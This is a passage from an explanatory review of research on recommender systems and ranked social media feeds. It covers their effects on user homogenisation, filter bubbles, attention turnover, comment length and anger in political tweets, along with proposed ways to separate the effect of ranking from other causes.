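Recommending the most popular items did the most to make random pairs of users more alike, but the personalised systems also had this effect. Users who got less value from their choices also tended to have become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes are likely to get less value because a simplified model of everybody's preferences fits them badly.

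The simulation depends on position strongly affecting what users choose. On average, users already know 98% of an item's value to them, and recommendations affect their choices only through rank. The standard formula multiplies an item's appeal by rank^−0.8, so an item in tenth place keeps 16% of its appeal. In the Reddit experiment, tenth place got 68% as many selections as first place. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and the simulation's researchers say their results held with other formulas. Still, a weaker effect of position should slow the feedback loop.

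Designers may also be able to weaken the loop by reweighting the training data to account for what the system promoted. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that this could reduce homogenisation while giving users more value. The problem may therefore lie in how a system learns from behaviour rather than in personalisation itself.

### Pulled towards the middle

Chaney and colleagues counted shared items, so two people who watched different videos about the same court case would count as having watched different things. Anwar and colleagues' simulation places items on a scale of genres, which can show whether people are converging on the same kind of thing.

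The researchers ran the simulation with 1,000 users for 100 rounds, starting with 10 items and adding five more each round. Most items and most users' favourite genres were near the middle of the scale. The researchers compared a world without recommendations with several kinds of recommender. Three of these used past consumption. One showed how many people had chosen each item, another gave more weight to choices by similar users, and the third combined the two.

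All three greatly reduced the differences between users but hardly changed the average user's own range. More people liked items near the middle, so those items were chosen more often. The recommender then favoured them, which led to them being chosen even more. Users with unusual tastes moved a long way towards the middle. Their range widened somewhat because they also consumed mainstream items, while the range of mainstream users shrank. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average.

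In a news app where most readers like national politics and a few like local planning disputes, for example, these recommenders would lead the planning enthusiasts to read more about national politics, but the politics readers would read no more about planning. The app's readers would have more in common, but only because the planning enthusiasts' reading had changed.

Showing users the true quality and genre of every item had the opposite effect. They stuck more closely to their own tastes, which strengthened filter bubbles. A recommender can therefore make people more alike because it is bad at identifying what each of them wants.

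Anwar and colleagues also tried comparing each item's popularity only with that of other items in its genre, so that a popular planning story wouldn't compete with stories about the president. This considerably widened each user's range, though users still became more alike than they were without recommendations. In the same model, a design that promoted good items from unusual genres increased both the range of individual users and the differences between them.

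### Seven rules for the same posts

The users in these models don't post anything, so none of the models resembles a social media platform very closely. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days on a platform where a thousand artificial users wrote, commented on and reacted to posts. Each feed showed ten posts at a time, none more than 72 hours old. The researchers compared seven rules for filling the feeds, including two versions of collaborative filtering, which recommends posts based on overlaps in what users have liked. The two versions gave nearly identical results, so the table includes only one.

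| Rule | Gini coefficient for posts | Recent posts shown to anyone | Gini coefficient for authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from everyone | 0.68 | 38.4% | 0.27 |
| Most popular posts from everyone | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.73 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.19 | 99.7% | 0.24 |
| Newest posts, 60% of them from followed accounts | 0.58 | 93.2% | 0.33 |
| Most popular posts, 60% of them from followed accounts | 0.84 | 74.5% | 0.72 |
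| A weighted mix of signals | 0.46 | 97.8% | 0.42 |

The Gini coefficients here measure how unequally the feeds showed different posts or authors, with 0 again meaning complete equality. Popularity ranking left more than 98% of recent posts and about half of the authors unseen. Under that rule, the number of reactions a post had at ten hours old correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with how often the feed showed it later.

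The simulated users had no preferences about what they read and picked a post at random from the ten in front of them, so the popular posts weren't any better than the others. Ranking by popularity turned pure luck into enormous differences in visibility, as the music chart had done more mildly with real people.

Listing the newest posts from everyone also spread visibility fairly unequally, since a post written in a busy hour can drop out of the top ten before many people see it. Reserving places for followed accounts made visibility much more equal, because different users then saw different new posts. But when the feed ranked those accounts' posts by popularity, the extra visibility went to authors who already had many connections. Nearly three-quarters of posts then reached at least one person, yet visibility was about as unequal among authors as with a single popularity chart.

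The excellent result for collaborative filtering needs the most caution. Reactions were random, so the system had no widely shared tastes to learn, and its recommendations were scattered. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, tastes clustered around the middle, and giving more weight to similar users' choices still pulled people towards mainstream items. Morini and colleagues note that other studies have found that collaborative filtering over-promotes popular items when trained on realistic data. They warn against taking their result as evidence that platforms' systems are free of this bias.

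Real ranked feeds seem to favour popular posts, as the X field experiment found. But this doesn't show that users saw the same posts, since the popular posts shown to one person may be about physics and those shown to another about football.

### A model of Italian Twitter

Simulated users with invented tastes can show what might happen, but not how large the effect would be on a real platform. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, came closer by fitting a model to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They collected posts by news outlets, politicians and parties, and used retweets of those posts to measure attention. The model estimates how often each user will retweet each account in a month:

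expected retweets = posts the user sees × share of those posts from the account × chance of retweeting one of them

If a user sees 200 posts, 5% of them come from a particular newspaper, and the user retweets a fifth of those, that makes 2 retweets. The model calculates all these quantities from the previous month's retweets and the number of posts each account published, using six adjustable parameters.

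| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| *b* | How many posts every user sees in a month, however active they are |
| *a* | How many more posts a user sees for each retweet they made the month before |
| α | How much the feed relies on the users most similar to this one, compared with everybody else |
| β | How strongly the feed concentrates on those users' favourite accounts |
| γ | How much extra space an account gets by posting more |
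| δ | How much a user's past habit of retweeting an account affects the chance of doing so again |

The last four are exponents. A value of 1 leaves differences unchanged, a higher value exaggerates them, and a lower value shrinks them. If γ were 0.5, for example, an account that posted four times as much as another would get only twice the space.

In the fitted model, α was above 1 and β, γ and δ were below 1, so Twitter appeared to choose posts mainly from a user's own history and that of very similar people, while spreading them across several of the accounts those people liked. Frequent posters got more space than others, but not in proportion to their output.

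Pisani and his co-authors compared the model with a simple forecast that each month would repeat the one before. The model did better in every one of the 55 months except March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers tuned the model's six parameters separately to each month it was tested on. More usefully, the model tracked month-to-month changes in the number of retweets and in the variety of accounts that users retweeted (correlations of 0.86 and 0.85). It was less accurate on how far audiences divided into separate groups (0.61).

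The researchers then changed the parameters to imitate four interventions, running 10,000 simulations for each month. To imitate a chronological feed, they removed the influence of other users and of favourite accounts. Each person saw only accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how much those accounts posted.

| Change, applied to every user | Retweets per user per month | Attention diversity (0 to 1) | Modularity |
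|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Videos that warn people about manipulation techniques | −1.6 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Prompts to think about accuracy | −0.3 | −0.0002 | About 0 |
| Halving α and γ | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

Attention diversity is the effective number of accounts a user retweets, calculated as 1/Σp², divided by the number of accounts in the model. Each month's filtered data contained between 75 and 90 accounts, so a rise of 0.012 is roughly one more equally retweeted account per person. The true effect may be nearly twice that, because diversity varied only 56% as much between months in the model as in the real data.

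Modularity measures how strongly a network divides into clusters. Here, two accounts have a strong link if the same people retweet them, so high modularity means that groups of accounts have largely separate audiences. The chronological feed reduced modularity in every simulation when all users had it, and in 86% of simulations when only a random tenth did.

The average loss of 1.5 retweets is modest, since the average user made between 11 and 52 a month. In about a third of the months, the chronological feed increased retweeting instead.

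Pisani and colleagues conclude that changing what people see improves the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond to it. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite even, because the videos and prompts affected only posts from accounts they had labelled untrustworthy, while the feed changes affected all accounts. Halving α and γ might give a platform a little more diversity without reducing retweets, although the benefits were only about a tenth of those from the chronological feed.

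### What the Italian model leaves out

The model counts sources, not topics. A user who goes from retweeting seven newspapers to eight scores higher, even if all eight are covering the same scandal. A user who follows only one newspaper gets the lowest possible score, even if they follow its reporting on courts, energy and schools.

The model also leaves out any benefit from introducing people to new accounts. It assumes users have no chance of retweeting an account unless they retweeted it the month before, so a view counts as wasted when the ranked feed shows someone an unfamiliar politician. In the X experiment, people who switched to the ranked feed did start following new accounts.

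The simulated chronological feed is unrealistic for a related reason. A real one includes every account the user follows, even those they read but never retweet. The researchers had no data on who followed whom, so they limited the feed to accounts each user had retweeted in the previous month. Its gain in diversity therefore comes entirely from spreading attention more evenly among those accounts.

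A deeper problem is that nobody recorded what users saw, so the model infers both exposure and interest from retweets. Retweets can't be used to tell whether a person ignored a newspaper's posts or never saw them. People with similar politics may retweet the same accounts because Twitter's ranking showed them the same posts, or because they had chosen to follow the same accounts. If the model attributes some of the effect of those choices to the ranking, it will overestimate the effect of removing the ranking.

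The results also cover only unusually dedicated users, those who retweeted at least one of the accounts in every month of a calendar year. This filter cut the number of users per month from between about 60,000 and 370,000 to between 7,393 and 9,432. The model keeps the accounts' posts fixed and restarts from real data each month, so neither politicians nor users can adapt to the new feed.

Even if all its assumptions held, the model wouldn't show whether the public as a whole was concentrating on fewer accounts. Pisani and colleagues report how evenly each user spreads their retweets and how separate the audiences are, but not what share of all retweets goes to the most popular accounts. A chronological feed could increase that share because it favours accounts that post constantly, while the fitted ranking limited their exposure. The researchers could check this with their existing simulations.

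### Can bubbles and homogenisation happen together?

Some earlier research treated filter bubbles and homogenisation as a trade-off, where less of one meant more of the other. Anwar and colleagues attribute this partly to how the two were defined. The studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Aridor and colleagues in effect measured filter bubbles as 1 / within-user diversity, and homogenisation as within-user diversity / between-user diversity. If within-user diversity rises while between-user diversity stays the same, the first measure must fall and the second must rise.

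Alongside their filter bubble measure (between-user diversity divided by within-user diversity), Anwar and colleagues define homogeneity as

1 / √(between-user diversity² + within-user diversity²)

If between-user diversity falls from 6 to 4 and within-user diversity falls from 4 to 1, the filter bubble effect rises from 1.5 to 4 and homogeneity rises from 0.14 to 0.24. People become more alike overall, but each person's range shrinks so much that they have less in common with people whose tastes differ from theirs.

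This could easily happen on a real platform. Suppose half of its users like news and the other half like sport. At first, the news readers follow a mix of courts, schools and energy, and the sports fans follow a dozen different teams. A year later, all the news readers are following one trial and all the sports fans are following one football club. Users within each half now read about the same thing, but the two halves still have no topic in common.

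Chaney and colleagues suggest that both problems may come from a system relying too heavily on what it has already learned about users. A system that has learned mostly what everyone likes pushes all users towards the same hits, while one that has learned what each group likes pushes the group's members towards that group's hits.

When each person's own range stays about the same, filter bubbles weaken as people become more alike. This is why the standard recommenders in the simulation by Anwar and colleagues had both effects.

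## Is online discussion getting simpler and moving on faster, and is ranking the cause?

Popular topics on Twitter came and went faster in the mid-2010s, comments on several platforms became shorter, and American political tweets became angrier. Ranking is unlikely to have started the first two trends, because both also happened in places without ranked feeds. The cause of the anger is less clear, because it began rising in 2016, the year Twitter introduced ranking and Donald Trump won his first presidential election.

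### Faster turnover at the top

*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly the public moves on by identifying the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter in each hour from 2013 to 2016, in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. The average time a hashtag spent in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016.

Fifty places over 8,760 hours give hashtags a total of 438,000 hours in the top 50 each year. In 2013, 25,031 hashtags shared those hours, and in 2016, 36,703 did, an increase of 47%. The average per hashtag therefore fell from about 17.5 hours to 11.9. These averages include all the hours a hashtag spent in the top 50 that year, even if it dropped out and came back. Faster turnover doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of topics, and over a year it may even widen the range.

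Hashtag use also rose and fell more steeply, but the average peak height hardly changed. The researchers looked for the same pattern in six other kinds of data.

| What they counted | Period | Did popularity rise and fall faster over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags on Twitter | 2013–2016 | Yes |
| Phrases in books | About 100 years | Yes |
| Ticket sales for Hollywood films | About 40 years | Yes |
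| Google searches | 2010–2018 | Yes |
| Comments on Reddit posts | 2010–2015 | Yes |
| Citations of physics papers | About 25 years | Hardly |
| Visits to Wikipedia articles | 2012–2017 | Hardly |

To explain the pattern, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues adapted a model that biologists use for species competing for food. In their version, topics compete for a limited supply of attention:

dLᵢ/dt = r_p Lᵢ (1 − (r_c/K) Yᵢ − c Σ Lⱼ)

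Lᵢ is the amount of content about topic *i*, and Yᵢ is the amount that has built up recently, with older content counting for less. People imitate one another, so a new topic grows, and r_p, the rate at which they produce content, sets how fast. They also get bored, at a speed set by r_c, the rate at which they consume content. The sum covers all the other topics, *c* sets how strongly they crowd out topic *i*, and K limits how large a topic can grow.

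With only one topic and no forgetting, the model has an exact solution. The topic's peak height is K r_p / (2 r_c), and the time it takes to rise and fall is proportional to 1/r_p. If people produce and consume content twice as fast, the peak stays the same and the topic lasts half as long. The researchers could reproduce Twitter's changes between 2013 and 2016 by raising both rates from 9 to 12. In the one-topic version, that increase would shorten a topic's life by a quarter. Twitter's figures give some support to a rising rate, since tweets containing a top-50 hashtag rose from two million to four million a week.

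The model fits well without any term for ranking. That doesn't rule ranking out, because it could be one reason people get through more content. In the X experiment, switching on the ranked feed raised engagement. But Twitter had no ranked feed until 2016, and the time hashtags spent in the top 50 had already been falling gradually since 2013. Attention to books and films also moved on faster, without any feed. University College Cork's *Abundance of information narrows our collective attention span*, a press release about the study, concluded that the changes "are not intrinsic to social media".

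The same pattern could still have different causes in different media. Films may fade faster because studios now open them in thousands of cinemas at once. Twitter already had a list of trending topics before it ranked the feed, and that list favours topics that are rising quickly. Twitter's changing user base may also have contributed, since people who joined later tweeted more and changed topics sooner than earlier users.

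Later models give platforms a larger role. Castaldo, Frasca and Venturini (2022), in *On Online Attention Dynamics*, argue that a platform that rewards trendiness can make attention move on faster and become more concentrated. *Junk News Bubbles* (2020) compares a simple model of this kind with data from 60 busy YouTube channels, treating each channel as a small public and each video as a topic. Short-lived videos and highly concentrated attention went together, as the model predicted. This doesn't show that YouTube's recommendations caused either, because even without them a news channel's videos go stale quickly and one big story can take most of its views. In the Twitter data, hashtags came and went faster, as predicted, but didn't reach higher peaks.

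### Shorter comments, but not everywhere

The main evidence that online language is getting simpler comes from Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments*, a preprint that *PNAS* later published as *Patterns of linguistic simplification on social media platforms over time*. They collected about 300 million English comments from eight platforms, the oldest from 1989 and the newest from January 2023. They then used three measures:

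- **Unique words:** the number of different words in a comment, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
- **Yule's K:** roughly 10,000 times the chance that two words picked at random from a comment are the same. A higher K means a poorer vocabulary.
- **Compression:** how much smaller a comment gets when ordinary file-compression software shrinks it. Repetitive text shrinks more.

The formula for Yule's K is

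K = 10,000 × (Σ V(i) × (i/N)² − 1/N)

where N is the number of words in the comment and V(i) is the number of different words that appear exactly *i* times. A comment with no repeated words scores 0. If a single word appears twice, a ten-word comment scores 200 and a five-word comment scores 800, so K is very erratic for short comments.

Di Marco and colleagues tested for trends with a regression that estimates a comment's year from its language. The table shows how much later (or earlier, if negative) the estimated date becomes when each measure rises by one standard deviation.

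| Platform | Years covered | Unique words | Yule's K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1992–2005 | −0.05 years | +0.01 years |
| YouTube | 2008–2022 | +0.66 years | +0.01 years |
| Facebook | 2010–2017 | −0.37 years | +0.08 years |
| Voat | 2015–2020 | −0.01 years | +0.01 years |
| Twitter | 2015–2022 | +4.18 years | +0.01 years |

Newer comments had fewer unique words on Facebook, Usenet (a system of discussion groups older than the web) and Voat (a site similar to Reddit that closed in 2020), but more on Twitter and YouTube. The directions of these trends are more informative than their sizes, because individual comments vary too much for any one to indicate much about its date. Yule's K, a measure of word repetition, has almost no relationship with a comment's date except on Facebook, so the evidence for poorer vocabulary comes mainly from one platform.

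Newer comments also compress less, which suggests they are less repetitive. Part of this difference may just reflect their shorter length, because very short texts barely compress and some even get bigger.

Shorter writing isn't necessarily simpler either. *The rising entropy of English in the attention economy* reports that the word entropy of American English, a measure of how varied and unpredictable its words are, rose during the twentieth century and is highest in the shortest media. It attributes this to people with too much to read preferring short texts that pack in a lot of information. Di Marco and colleagues didn't measure argument, sentence structure or specialised vocabulary, so their results don't show whether comments lost any of these.

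The clearest evidence against ranking as the original cause comes from Usenet, where comments came to contain fewer unique words between 1992 and 2005 without a ranked feed. Twitter conversations also became shorter within a few years while the site was still chronological, according to *Spatio-Temporal Variation of Conversational Utterances on Twitter*. The paper adds that speaking turns have been getting shorter for two centuries. Some changes in that period brought tweets closer to standard English. *Out of vocabulary words decrease, running texts prevail and hashtags coalesce* (2015) found fewer non-dictionary words on Twitter and more continuous text.

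The number of unique words on Twitter rose in the years after ranking arrived. This doesn't show that ranking enriched people's language, because Twitter also doubled its character limit from 140 to 280 in 2017, and people with more room will use more words however their feed is ordered. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (2022) examines the new limit.

Facebook ranked its feed while its comments were getting shorter, so ranking could have contributed there. But many people also moved from keyboards to phones in those years, and typing on a phone discourages long comments. The people commenting may also have changed. Di Marco and colleagues compared people who commented about equally often, but they didn't follow the same people from year to year. *Involvement drives complexity of language in online debates* (2025) links complex language to involvement in a debate,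 so an influx of casual commenters could shorten the average comment even if nobody changed how they wrote.

AI-written text can't explain much of this, because the newest comments date from about two months after ChatGPT's release.

### Angrier tweets

*The Rise of Anger* (2026), a Harvard working paper, reports that the share of sentences expressing anger in American voters' tweets about policy rose by 35% between 2013 and 2025. In tweets by members of Congress, the share rose by 72%. Speeches on the floor of Congress are now the angriest they have been since the 1870s, which is as far back as the researchers traced them.

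Earlier versions of *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025) reported larger rises. The December figures in the table come from slides by Algan and colleagues.

| Version | Sample | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 679,760 tweets by the 762 people who most often retweeted official party accounts | Emotional tweets rose from 40% to 85% of the total |
| December 2025 | 690,000 tweets containing policy keywords, from a random sample | Anger up 102% |
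| December 2025 | 6.4 million tweets by 15,493 people matched to voter records | Anger up 95% |
| December 2025 | 3 million tweets about climate change, ending in April 2023 | Anger up 30% |
| 2026 | Tweets by people matched to voter records | Anger up 35% |

The estimate for voters fell from 95% to 35% between versions, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than its size. The July sample consisted of extremely partisan people, so it is a poor guide to anyone else. The figures are also relative changes, so if a quarter of sentences were angry to begin with, a 35% rise would bring the share to about 34%.

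Algan and colleagues had an AI model label the emotion in 200,000 sentences, then trained a simpler program on those labels to classify the rest. Their instructions to the model list "anger" twice among the possible answers. If that isn't just a typo on the slide, it might make the tweets look angrier overall, but it wouldn't by itself create a rise in anger over time.

According to the December slides, about 80% of the rise in anger came from the same people becoming angrier, and about 20% came from changes in who was tweeting.

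*Rage in the age of X* (Harford, 2026, *Financial Times*) describes the share of angry political tweets as steady at about 25% until 2016, then rising to between 40% and 50% by 2020. The timing fits ranking and Trump equally well as explanations. Harford considers both, along with the possibility that people were angry about real problems.

Social rewards may also have contributed, since angry tweets get around 60% more retweets than unemotional ones. But this would suggest that ranking played a part only if the advantage grew when ranking began. The Harvard team could check this by estimating the advantage separately for the years before and after 2016.

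In France, anger in political posts on X has risen by more than 66% since the Gilets jaunes protests began in late 2018, according to Algan's *La démocratie émotionnelle est-elle gouvernable?* (2026). Assuming that Twitter introduced the ranked feed in both countries at the same time, the two increases should have begun at about the same time if ranking were the main cause. They began two years apart, which suggests that political events mattered more, although ranking may have amplified the anger once it started.

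Anger has also risen outside social media. Algan reports that the share of emotional speeches in the French National Assembly grew from about 22% in the early 2010s to nearly 40% after 2022. However, French politicians now write some of these speeches for clips on X and TikTok, so feeds affect parliament too. Algan also cites Gallup surveys in which negative emotions rose by about 43% worldwide between 2016 and 2022, as evidence that the change goes beyond social media users and algorithms. Those years include a pandemic, so the surveys are weak evidence about any particular cause.

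Some changes in politicians' language began long before social media feeds. *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches reveals a shift from evidence* (2024) found that evidence-based language in Congress has been declining since the mid-1970s. Politicians also express more anger when they are in opposition. Ranking can't explain that pattern, because Twitter didn't start or stop ranking whenever power changed hands. Algan and colleagues report that citizens' anger has stayed high since 2016. A lasting change, such as the introduction of ranking, could explain that more easily.

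Two studies of tweets by members of Congress don't settle whether incivility and anger began rising before feeds were ranked, though they seem to suggest it. Stanford HAI describes an analysis of 1.3 million tweets since 2009, which found rising incivility and attributed part of it to politicians learning from likes and retweets. The Star's *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House?* (2022) puts the rise at 23% between 2009 and 2019, but feeds were ranked for several of those years. PsyPost's *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds* reports that the increase in angry tweets began before Trump's presidency. He took office in January 2017, so the increase could still have started after the ranked feed was introduced.

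Discussion did not become angrier on every subject. *Understanding Perceptions and Attitudes in Breast Cancer Discussions on Twitter* (2019) found that anger in ordinary people's tweets about breast cancer had been falling since 2013. Outside social media, *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years* (2026) reports that the tone of American economic news has stayed stable. If ranking makes people angrier, it seems to do so only on some subjects.

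### How to separate ranking from everything else

Researchers could take advantage of platforms having introduced ranking at different times. They would measure the same outcome, such as anger or comment length, on several platforms over many years and fit

Y(p, t) = a(p) + b(t) + τ × R(p, t) + error

Here Y is the outcome on platform *p* in month *t*. The term a(p) accounts for lasting differences between platforms, and b(t) for whatever affects all of them in a given month, such as an election. R is 1 if the platform had a ranked feed that month and 0 otherwise, so τ is the estimated effect of ranking. Suppose the share of posts that are angry rises from 25% to 40% on a platform that introduces ranking, and from 25% to 35% on one that doesn't. The estimated effect of ranking is then 5 percentage points, and the other 10 are attributed to events that affected both platforms.

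Comparing platforms shows the effect of ranking only if they would have changed by the same amount without it. An election might easily raise anger more on Twitter than on a site for sharing holiday photographs, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the difference to ranking. Comparing countries would help, because if a platform introduces ranking everywhere at once, the effect of ranking should also appear in countries with no election that year. Comparing political posts with posts about gardening would be another check.

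To account for the other explanations, researchers should follow the same people over time and compare posts written on phones separately from those written on computers. They should also treat a new character limit as a separate change. Data from after 2022 need extra care, because AI-written posts could alter length, vocabulary and tone at the same time.

Garz and Szucs's study of German newspapers and Shen's of American ones used similar reasoning, but both examined changes to an existing ranking system, so they don't show what happened when ranking was first introduced. A platform could study this more directly by keeping a random group of users on the chronological feed for several years, although these users would still see posts by people writing for the ranked feed.

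Randomly assigning users to different feeds wouldn't help much in testing whether ranking makes discussion move on faster. Everyone on a platform affects how a hashtag rises and falls, so users with different feeds still share the same top 50 hashtags. Researchers would need to compare whole platforms, or countries where people mostly talk among themselves.

### Issues and institutions

Hashtags could be fading faster even if people discuss each issue for as long as before. A long court case might produce separate hashtags for the opening arguments, a witness and the verdict, each popular for only a day, while people discuss the case for months. Researchers could test this by grouping hashtags about the same issue and measuring how long the group stays popular.

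The acceleration may not have affected small institutions much. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that it was weaker among less popular Twitter hashtags, and a hashtag about a school board is unlikely to reach the world's top 50.

Di Marco and colleagues chose comments by subject, so their language study can show how comments about vaccines changed, but not whether people moved on from vaccines to something else. The anger figures have the same limitation, because the researchers selected tweets with words such as "immigration", "budget" and "Supreme Court". Anger in those tweets could double whether the amount of discussion about the Supreme Court rose, fell or stayed the same.

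The random sample behind the December figures might help fill this gap, because it is a roughly fixed proportion of everything posted on Twitter. Counting its tweets that mention the Supreme Court, Congress or the Senate each month would show roughly how much people talked about those institutions over time, angrily or otherwise.
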